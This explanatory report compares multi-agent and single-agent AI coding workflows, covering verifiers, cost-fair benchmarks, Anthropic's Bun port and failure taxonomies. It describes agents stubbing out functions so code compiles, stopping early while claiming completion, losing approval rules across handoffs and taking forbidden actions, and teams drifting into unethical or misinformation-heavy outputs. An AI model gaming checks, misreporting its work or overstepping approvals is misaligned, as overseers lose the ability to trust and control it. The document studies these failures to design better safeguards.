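A test run gives the verifier evidence that doesn't depend on any model's beliefs about the code. Xiang and colleagues note that their study probably understates what a reviewer with tools can do, because its reviewers couldn't execute anything. The same applies to the studies by Song and by Jin and Chen, so a verifier that runs the code could have much lower miss and false-alarm rates than the reviewers in these studies.

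Passing tests can still leave faults in place. All 48 versions in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had first passed 200 random tests. A program that fails on 387 inputs in a million has about a 93 per cent chance of passing 200 such tests:

(1 − 0.000387)^200 ≈ 0.93

Tests aimed at unusual cases would find more errors, but someone has to think of those cases. If the author agent writes the tests, it may misread the requirement the same way in both the code and the tests, and the tests will then pass despite the error. A verifier that writes its own tests from the requirement, without seeing the author's tests, reduces this risk unless the requirement is ambiguous.

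Tests also cover only part of what a project needs. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests 38 per cent of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had problems with documentation, and three had problems with formatting or types. METR estimated that changes that passed would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work.

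The model is several generations old, the agent had only basic tools, and METR's staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, judged the changes, so the study can't show how often current agents produce code that is ready to merge. The gap it found still matters when designing a verifier. A script can check types and formatting as easily as it runs tests, but a model or a person usually has to judge whether the documentation is clear or the new tests cover the right cases.

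## Whether several agents do better than one at the same cost

If a workflow with verifiers scores higher than a single agent, the extra computation may explain it, as zby suggested, rather than the separate contexts.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose one agent scores 60 with 100,000 tokens, and a team of agents running the same model scores 70 with 300,000. To interpret the 10-point gain, a researcher also needs to know what one agent scores with 300,000 tokens. The gain then splits into two parts:

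gain = (team at 300,000 − single at 300,000) + (single at 300,000 − single at 100,000)

If the single agent scores 68 with the larger budget, the extra tokens account for 8 points of the 10-point gain, and splitting the work among several agents accounts for the other 2.

A fair test would give a single agent and a team of agents the same model, tools and total token budget. It would also count errors by type, such as skipped items, false claims of completion, faulty work that passed review and violated instructions. A total score can hide the fact that a team skips fewer items but breaks more code where two agents' changes meet.

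Agentic laziness makes it hard to equalise token use, because an agent with a limit of 300,000 tokens may stop after 100,000 and report that it has finished. If a test gives both systems the same limit, this early stop counts against the single agent, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a user would get from each system. To find out whether separate agents add anything once early stopping is removed, the test has to make the single agent continue, for example with a completion gate, until both systems have used the same number of tokens.

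Cost can mean tokens, money or hours, and these do not always rise together. For instance, parallel agents can save time without saving tokens. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) tracks how each design choice changes both reward and cost, rather than relying on a single budget. It uses one lead-and-worker design on all 200 ProgramBench tasks.

### Anthropic's research system

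In June 2025, Anthropic described a multi-agent system for searching for information, not writing code, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents. On Anthropic's internal test, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

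The 90 per cent gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 40 to 76 points, for example. The test also did not give the single agent and the multi-agent system equal budgets. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance.

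Anthropic had little reason to play down the benefit of its own design, so its emphasis on token use is good evidence that computation mattered a great deal. But the 80 per cent figure can't be used to work out how much of the 90.2 per cent gain came from tokens, because the two figures come from different tests and the first describes how scores varied, not what caused the team's advantage. A well-organised search might also use more tokens because it has found more leads to follow.

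### Teams and single agents with the same thinking budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with teams on questions that require linking several facts, but not on coding. Each system had the same limit on tokens for intermediate reasoning, which the agents in a team had to share. In the sequential design, a planner split the question into steps, and each worker passed its result to the next. Other designs used debate or gave each worker a different role. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

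| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Separate roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

The first row means little, because 100 tokens were too few for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens the single agent did best, and at 10,000 most of the teams did nearly as well. The token limits were maximums, so systems under the same limit could use different amounts. In one comparison at 1,000 tokens, the sequential team running Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent but answered fewer questions correctly.

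Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context of a single agent and M the messages that agents in a team write from that context. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message cannot reveal more about the answer than the text it came from. A single agent with the full context could write the same message to itself and draw the same conclusion, so the best possible single agent does at least as well as the team.

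Real models use their context imperfectly, so a team might do better than a single agent. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the context given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70 per cent the sequential team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics hurt both, and the single agent kept its lead. These results give some support to the idea that separate agents help when one agent can no longer use its context properly, but few coding sessions have context as corrupted as in the 70 per cent test.

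The inequality also assumes that one agent's context can hold all the information the team has. Fifty subagents that each read different files may together take in far more text than fits in one context window. The team then has information that the single agent lacks, and the mathematics does not establish which will do better.

### Gains in finance, losses in planning

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested a wider range of work, including coding. They ran models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned work to the agents and cross-checked their results. In decentralised teams, agents debated with each other, and hybrid teams combined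 an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. A fan-out workflow without verifiers resembles the independent design, and adding verification brings it closer to the centralised one.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
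| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can study a company's filings while another reads the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the previous one. A single agent crafted an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A centralised team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory.

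On SWE-bench Verified, three of the four multi-agent designs scored only 1 to 3 percentage points below the single agent. Each model attempted 20 issues, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The result gives no reason to use a team for an ordinary software issue, but it does not show that most teams do worse than a single agent.

One of the study's figures is easy to misread. Independent teams had an "error amplification" of 17.2 and centralised teams 4.4, against 1 for a single agent. This is an estimate, from the record of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Their average success rate was 37.0 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent for single agents, so their failure rate was higher by a factor of

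(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) ≈ 1.18

Centralised teams overlooked needed information in 8.3 per cent of cases, against 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents, and contradicted themselves in 9.1 per cent, against 12.3 to 18.7 per cent. An orchestrator that checks results seems to reduce these errors. Yet centralised teams succeeded in 46.3 per cent of tasks, almost exactly as often as single agents, so other problems offset the benefit of making fewer of these errors.

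It is unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every design, but also an overhead of 58 to 515 per cent for teams. That overhead almost exactly matches the percentage increase in turns, so the teams may have taken more and shorter turns within the same budget. But centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, at almost the same success rate, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If so, their failure to improve on coding tasks is stronger evidence against them, and part of the gain on finance tasks may come from the extra computation.

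Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software issues and command-line tasks. It is plausible because a team has less to gain when one agent already does well. But the statistical term for the rule was no longer significant once they accounted for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The term that remained significant shows only that every design tends to do better on tasks where a single agent does well. Adding agents can also hurt when a single agent succeeds less than 45 per cent of the time, as on Terminal-Bench, where centralised teams did 19 per cent worse than a single agent.

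### Building software with current models

The strongest models in that study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old or older. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares single agents with parallel subagents on building whole code repositories, using models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the delta task, Opus 5.5 scored 78.4 alone for $94 and 81.3 with subagents for $217. On the solar task, it scored 81.3 alone for $102 and 91.5 with subagents for $167.

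However, the single Opus agent stopped early, so a completion gate might have closed part of the gap. When the researchers extended the run of a single agent in Codex, it finished above the team on solar. GPT-5.6 Sol also stopped on its own on four hard tasks from NL2Repo, a benchmark in which agents build a software library from a written description. The team finished 6 to 10 points higher on three of them. These gains may come more from the team continuing to work than from separating contexts.

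The teams' advantage disappeared where costs were nearly equal. On a set of NL2Repo tasks, the main agent delegated in every team run, and the team runs cost 0.9 to 1.4 times as much as the single agent's. The single agent averaged 94.4 and the team 90.5. Using the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 for the subagents lowered the team's average to 88.0. In the extended runs, teams led the single agent after equal time, but at equal cost they overtook it only late. Even then, they could fall behind if an edit broke code that other parts depended on, and such edits caused more test failures for teams than for single agents.

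Salle and colleagues left to future work a comparison of subagents with compaction, which replaces an agent's context with a summary, though they cite an earlier comparison of compaction with swarms of subagents by the developers of Kimi K2.5, an open model. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* provides related evidence, because it also tested a single agent whose context the researchers cleared. This agent started faster than an ordinary single agent and, on one task, closed most of the gap to the team. Most of the benefit on that task therefore came from a clean context, which does not require several agents. This agrees with the trading experiment in which emptying the context stopped drift from growing. But it is only one task, and clearing the context is not the same as compaction.

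A developer could also spend the money on several attempts by the same agent. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a method that cuts the cost of a run by up to half, partly by never summarising an earlier summary. Spending the savings on more attempts raised scores on Terminal-Bench by more than 10 percentage points, for less than the cost of two ordinary runs. A team of agents that costs three times as much as one agent should therefore have to beat the best of three attempts by that agent, if a test or a judge can pick out the best.

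*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared single agents on code review with teams whose members specialised in different aspects of quality. The single agents wrote review comments and revised code about as well as the teams, and sometimes better. This is a reason to doubt that assigning security, bugs and style to separate agents improves the review of one change. It is weaker evidence about a review of 50 separate items, where the main risk is that an agent never reaches the last ones.

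Larger teams can also look more efficient than they are when token use is measured per agent. In the application-building tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew. For example, eight agents using 100,000 tokens each would use more in total than four using 150,000 each.

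### The Bun port

Anthropic's best-known example of a dynamic workflow is the conversion of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. Many of Bun's crashes came from memory-management mistakes, which Rust's compiler can often catch. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that about 50 workflows ran over 11 days, with as many as 64 agents at once.

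He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. A workflow then worked out how long each piece of stored data had to remain in memory, and two reviewers checked each proposal. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflows used as a work queue.

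Each reviewer had its own context window and instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the code compiled without errors but would have freed memory that another component was still using, and then freed it again. A reviewer noticed the problem and suggested the correct line.

Bun's developers had already written a test suite with more than a million checks in TypeScript, so they could run it on the Rust version without translating it. Sumner reports that the full suite passed on all six platforms before he merged the change, and that nobody had skipped or deleted a test. Anthropic reports a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. This is probably an earlier result, since the newsletter *99% Bun-in-Rust, Codex Remote Control & the Rate-Limit Sleight of Hand* (11 May 2026) gives the same percentage for one platform, Linux x64.

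The published line counts also differ, mostly because they measure different things.

| Lines | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 535,496 | The original Zig code, without comments |
| About 750,000 | The Rust code, according to Anthropic's announcement |
| About 780,000 | The Rust code when Sumner wrote in July |
| 1,009,272 | All lines added by the merged change |

The two Rust figures could differ because of rounding and two months of further work. The largest number probably includes material other than Rust code, so dividing it by the Zig figure would exaggerate how much the code grew.

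The workflows needed close supervision. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output and having Claude change their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing a working copy began running Git commands that interfered with one another's changes. He banned those commands and split the work among four working copies. Later, agents made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, until he gave the reviewers a stricter rule.

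At Anthropic's public prices, the work before the merge cost about $165,000, or $114 for each original file. The agents read 5.9 billion new input tokens and 72 billion from the cache, so about 92 per cent of what they read was repeated text. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

By July, he knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always evaluates its argument, whereas Rust removes `debug_assert!` from release builds. One such argument contained a necessary function call, so the call was missing from the released program, an error that two reviewers and a million checks had missed. Even so, the port works well enough for Anthropic to use it in Claude Code. Willison found evidence of this in his own installation,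 which contained the version number of an unreleased version of Bun.

The port shows that a large workflow can produce working software, but it had no control run. The existing tests gave the agents an objective target, and the Zig code already specified what almost every function should do. Sumner also had years of experience with the code and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which was stronger than any model available to the public. In a control run, one agent with the same model, guide, tests and budget would work through the files in a simple loop, with a fresh context for each file. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many errors the reviewers or the separate contexts prevented.

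Parallel work clearly saved time, though. Up to 64 agents worked for 11 days, which amounts to at most 704 days of work for one agent, or nearly two years. A single agent could hardly have finished in a few weeks, so parallel agents would have been worth using even if they made as many mistakes as one.

### Which tasks are likely to gain

In 2025, Cognition argued against multi-agent systems because they split context among agents, which then make conflicting decisions. The broken edits in the repository experiments and the collision over Git are the kinds of failure we would expect if Cognition is right. In the Git collision, each agent ran a command that would have been reasonable if it had been working alone.

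The argument seems weaker for work like the Bun port, where Sumner settled the main decisions in a shared guide before the translation began, and the compiler and tests exposed many of the remaining conflicts. A team designing a new application has no finished program to copy, and many decisions come up only as the agents write the code. If two agents make different assumptions about a data format, their code may pass separate reviews but fail when combined.

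The structure of a task therefore predicts whether a team will help better than its size does. Teams did best where the parts of the task were independent, as in financial analysis, and worst where each step depended on the previous one. They also had more to gain when a single agent did badly or stopped early, although a completion gate may fix early stopping with less compute. So a security review of 50 unrelated items suits a team better than a search for one fault that runs through several connected files.

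## How the three failures return among several agents

Suppose a user asks for a security review of 50 items and adds that no agent may change code until the user approves the findings. In an orchestrated run, a worker with one item and a short context has little opportunity to stop early or forget the rule. But the list of items may be incomplete, the rule may never reach the workers, and the agent that merges their results may drop a correct finding.

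### A taxonomy of failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known catalogue of such problems, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The researchers developed it from 150 records of runs with the help of six human annotators, then used a language model to label 1,642 records from seven multi-agent frameworks. Four of MAST's 14 failure modes closely resemble Anthropic's three failures.

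| Failure mode | Share of labelled failures | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | 6.2% | Agentic laziness |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | Goal drift |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Self-preferential bias, in part |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | Self-preferential bias, in part |

The match is loose for verification, because a verifier can go wrong without any bias towards its own work. The figures are also shares of failures, so readers can't tell from them how many runs ended early or drifted, or whether a single agent would have done better. The labels are uncertain too. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without an error message and that language-model judges disagree about the cause. According to *Maat* (2026), the shares also changed between revisions of the MAST paper, and the systems it covers date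 from 2025 or earlier. MAST is therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as a guide to how often current workflows fail.

A newer taxonomy, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), covers agents that hold private information and act for different people. It excludes three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history and repetition of steps, on the grounds that they do not arise when each agent has its own context. That claim gives some support to Anthropic's case for separate contexts, but it seems too strong for a coding workflow, where one worker can still repeat steps or compact its own conversation. The taxonomy also adds failures that occur only when agents have private information or serve different people.

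### Missing items and idle workers

If an agent draws up the list, as in Anthropic's sample script, it may overlook an item, and the finished report won't show that it is missing. Using a cheaper model for the agent that delegates the work could make this worse. In *The Harness Effect* (2026), an evaluation of orchestration for business use, delegation to subagents scored 0.86 and 0.85 for reliability with the two strongest models but only 0.42 to 0.45 with fast, cheap ones.

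A worker can also fail without telling the orchestrator. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied search systems in which one model, the orchestrator, has another, the executor, look things up. In one case, the orchestrator told the executor to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The executor couldn't retrieve them and didn't report the problem, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Instructing executors to report such failures, or banning reworded repeats of earlier queries, brought only limited gains. In a code review, it is therefore safer for the script itself to check the log of opened files, as in the completion gate for the 80 files.

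Researchers have also called an agent "lazy" when it contributes little to a team, whether or not it makes a false claim. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns at a mathematics problem. A planner decides the next step and an executor carries it out. Both are the same Qwen2.5 model with different prompts. After reinforcement learning, the executor often returned a blank message or just summarised the planner's message.

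To measure each agent's influence, the researchers hid one of its messages from the model's attention and calculated how much the probabilities of the next output changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the second agent's influence fell almost to zero during training.

Zhang and colleagues trace this to a formula that divides each turn's contribution to training by the number of turns in the run:

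g = Z / T

Here g is the size of the update from one turn, Z is that turn's contribution before the division, and T is the number of turns. If two runs earn the same reward and have equal Z, the update per turn is Z/2 in a two-turn run and Z/4 in a four-turn run, so training reinforces each turn of the shorter run twice as strongly. Runs with a lazy agent were shorter early in training, so the formula favoured them.

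This explains only what happens after a success. When a run fails, the same division gives shorter runs a larger penalty per turn, although the paper claims the opposite. The formula is therefore probably only part of the cause, which fits the finding that removing the division did not fully solve the problem.

The researchers also rewarded messages that influenced the next step and trained the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helped. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the original pair averaged 52.0 on seven mathematics benchmarks, a single trained agent averaged 55.1, and the pair with the new training averaged 58.4. Without the new training, a prompt discouraging trivial replies raised the original pair's score on one benchmark from 74.4 to only 75.6.

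These were small models working on mathematics, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude is trained in a similar way. But the result is consistent with Greenblatt's explanation of early stopping, that training can favour doing less when the reward is the same. Adding a second agent does not remove that incentive.

### Rules that weaken on the way to the worker

Most Claude Code subagents start without the user's conversation, so an instruction not to change any code reaches them only if their brief includes it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every brief state the exact question, the allowed files and actions, the answer's format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty.

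A handoff can mention a rule without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this on simulated office tasks in which a required approval was missing. In one, a company wanted to send a summary to a vendor before a security review. A reviewer with the full record correctly identified the missing approval in all 1,296 trials. A model then wrote a handoff to an executor, which chose an action without access to the full policy. In the vendor example, the handoff described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the executor tried to send the summary.

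| How the handoff treated the rule | Rule weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it but kept set fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Put a plan or deadline first | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left the approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The researchers created the conditions that led to these weaker handoffs, and the executor's default policy was not to stop for a caveat alone. The percentages therefore show how much damage a bad handoff can do, not how often agents write one.

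Sun and colleagues also tested remedies on 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. They ran each handoff through two executor setups, which chose the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of cases without a remedy. Restoring the full rule to the handoff reduced this to zero. Leaving the handoff unchanged but telling the executor to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6 per cent. Restoring the rule is the better remedy in a longer workflow, because an agent further down the chain may receive the same handoff without the instruction to check.

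The wording of the rule matters too. In a separate test, adding an explicit stop label cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, but stating only the missing requirement cut it just to 73.4 per cent. For the security review, "do not change any code" should therefore work better than "the user's approval is pending".

A worker may also lack the information to follow a rule. If the user allows at most 20 changed files in the whole run, an agent editing one file can't tell whether that file is the twentieth or the twenty-first. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, would check each rule as close to the action as possible, at a level that has the necessary information. Here that level is the script, which can count the files.

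### Anthropic's study of AI organisations

The most detailed comparison of how teams and single agents handle conflicting goals is *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which comes largely from Anthropic. The paper tests both on the same 12 tasks, in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. In ten tasks, agents acting as consultants exchanged emails and wrote a business proposal. In the other two, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents, which approved one another's work.

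With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. For example, a bank wanted to earn more from lending, and its most profitable customers included poor households that often paid late fees. The single agent refused to target those customers, but the team proposed finding them by postcode. Shen and colleagues report in their summary of the study that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

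Single agents refused more often, and refusals received high ethics scores. But excluding refusals only narrowed the average gap in the consultancy tasks from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also gave the teams lower scores, so the gap does not depend on a language-model judge.

The size of the gap depended on the model and the task. The table shows how far the team's ethics score fell below the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

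| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, so the gap between working alone and in a team stayed the same. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, and GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone. A team therefore doesn't necessarily behave worse than its members, but testing the members separately doesn't show how the team will behave.

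Shen and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that agents lost sight of ethics when their subtask didn't mention it. Consultants with broad roles raised concerns, while those assigned to search the web or project revenue mostly just did that work. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding the ethical goal to every subtask. The tasks also forced a choice between two goals, which an ordinary security review would rarely do.

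### Drift across handoffs

One news run shows how a goal can change as a team divides the work. The request was for a program that would recommend 50 articles and attract as many readers as possible, with less than 5 per cent misinformation. The team's documentation raised the limit to 20 per cent. A different agent wrote the code that ranked the articles:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

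If confidence is 0.8, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets a priority of 0.87, while one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.31. The code therefore put the misleading articles first, and 88 per cent of the final recommendations were misinformation. A single agent on the same task kept the 5 per cent limit in its documentation and ranked articles lower for misinformation. Its recommendations were 20 per cent misinformation, which also broke the limit but by much less. Shen and colleagues chose this pair of runs as an illustration, so the difference is not typical.

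They say the contradiction arose because neither agent could see the other's work. But the coding agents shared a codebase, so they could presumably have read each other's files. The contradiction more likely arose because nobody had given either agent the job of comparing the files.

In the trading experiments on drift, a single agent could see the correct goal but continued its earlier behaviour. When the goal drifts across handoffs, an agent can follow its brief perfectly and still do the wrong thing, because the brief has changed along the way. Clearing that agent's context or reminding it of its brief won't help.

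Compaction falls between the two, because a single agent also continues from a rewritten account of its task. In an experiment from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), two models received the same summary of a content-moderation task, but the summary had left out a rule against suspending accounts without approval. One model asked for approval anyway, and the other suspended five accounts. A multi-agent workflow has many more points where an agent can rewrite the task, and the agent that receives the new version may never have seen the original.

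When each agent works from the previous agent's account, these changes can accumulate, as losses do over repeated compactions. A script can avoid this by attaching the user's original request, word for word, to every brief. With a 500-token request and 50 workers, this adds 25,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the estimate for the whole review.

Sun and colleagues' experiments support copying a rule directly but did not test copying an entire request. A worker that receives the full request might start on the other 49 items, so the brief still has to identify that worker's part.

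### Careless approvals and lost objections

A verifier in a separate context may not check the work. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the change without looking for conflicts with their own code. In one run, an agent devised an evaluation strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent responsible for the ranking had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway. Because the reviewer was approving another agent's idea, self-preferential bias does not explain why the faulty work passed.

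The researchers suggest, but don't test, that each agent may assume someone else is responsible for ethics. The reviewers may instead have treated passing tests as sufficient. Either way, the script should accept a verifier's approval only with evidence of a check the verifier has made, such as a new test and its result.

Correct objections can also disappear before the final report. Some consultants ignored emails about ethical concerns and stopped writing to the agents that had sent them, so the agent writing the proposal was less likely to take those concerns into account. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two similar cases from teams that estimated probabilities. In one, a correct minority view was abandoned after other agents criticised it. In the other, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier agents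 had found real evidence. These individual cases can't show how often this happens.

Even when a workflow delivers every finding to the merging agent, that agent may reject a correct one. In *Lost in Delegation*, an executor correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator believed the date was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." This is close to self-preferential bias, because the orchestrator trusted its own belief over the evidence it had requested. In a security review, a merging agent could dismiss a newly discovered type of vulnerability in the same way.

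If the workers use different models, the merging agent may also favour findings written in a familiar style. The earlier experiments on self-preference make this plausible, but their judges scored or chose between answers and did not merge reports. The script could require the merging agent to list every rejected finding with a reason, so the user can check the rejections.

### Checking the result against the original request

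A verifier that sees only a worker's brief will approve work that matches it, even if the brief is wrong. At least one check therefore has to use the user's original request. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall objective to ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company, task success improved by 15.6 per cent. This is direct evidence that such a check helps, but it comes from an older system on programming tasks and doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting drift.

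*Maat* proposes using ordinary code for such checks at every handoff. The code would compare each output with the original requirement and look for missing fields. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checks on individual handoffs can't replace a check on the combined result, because parts that each work as designed can still fail together.

Some of these final checks are simple. The news dataset came with labels for misinformation, so a script could have run the finished program on labelled articles and compared the share of misinformation with the 5 per cent limit. In the security review, comparing the repository before and after the run would show whether any agent had changed the code. Giving the workers and verifiers read-only access would prevent such changes, even if they were never told the rule.
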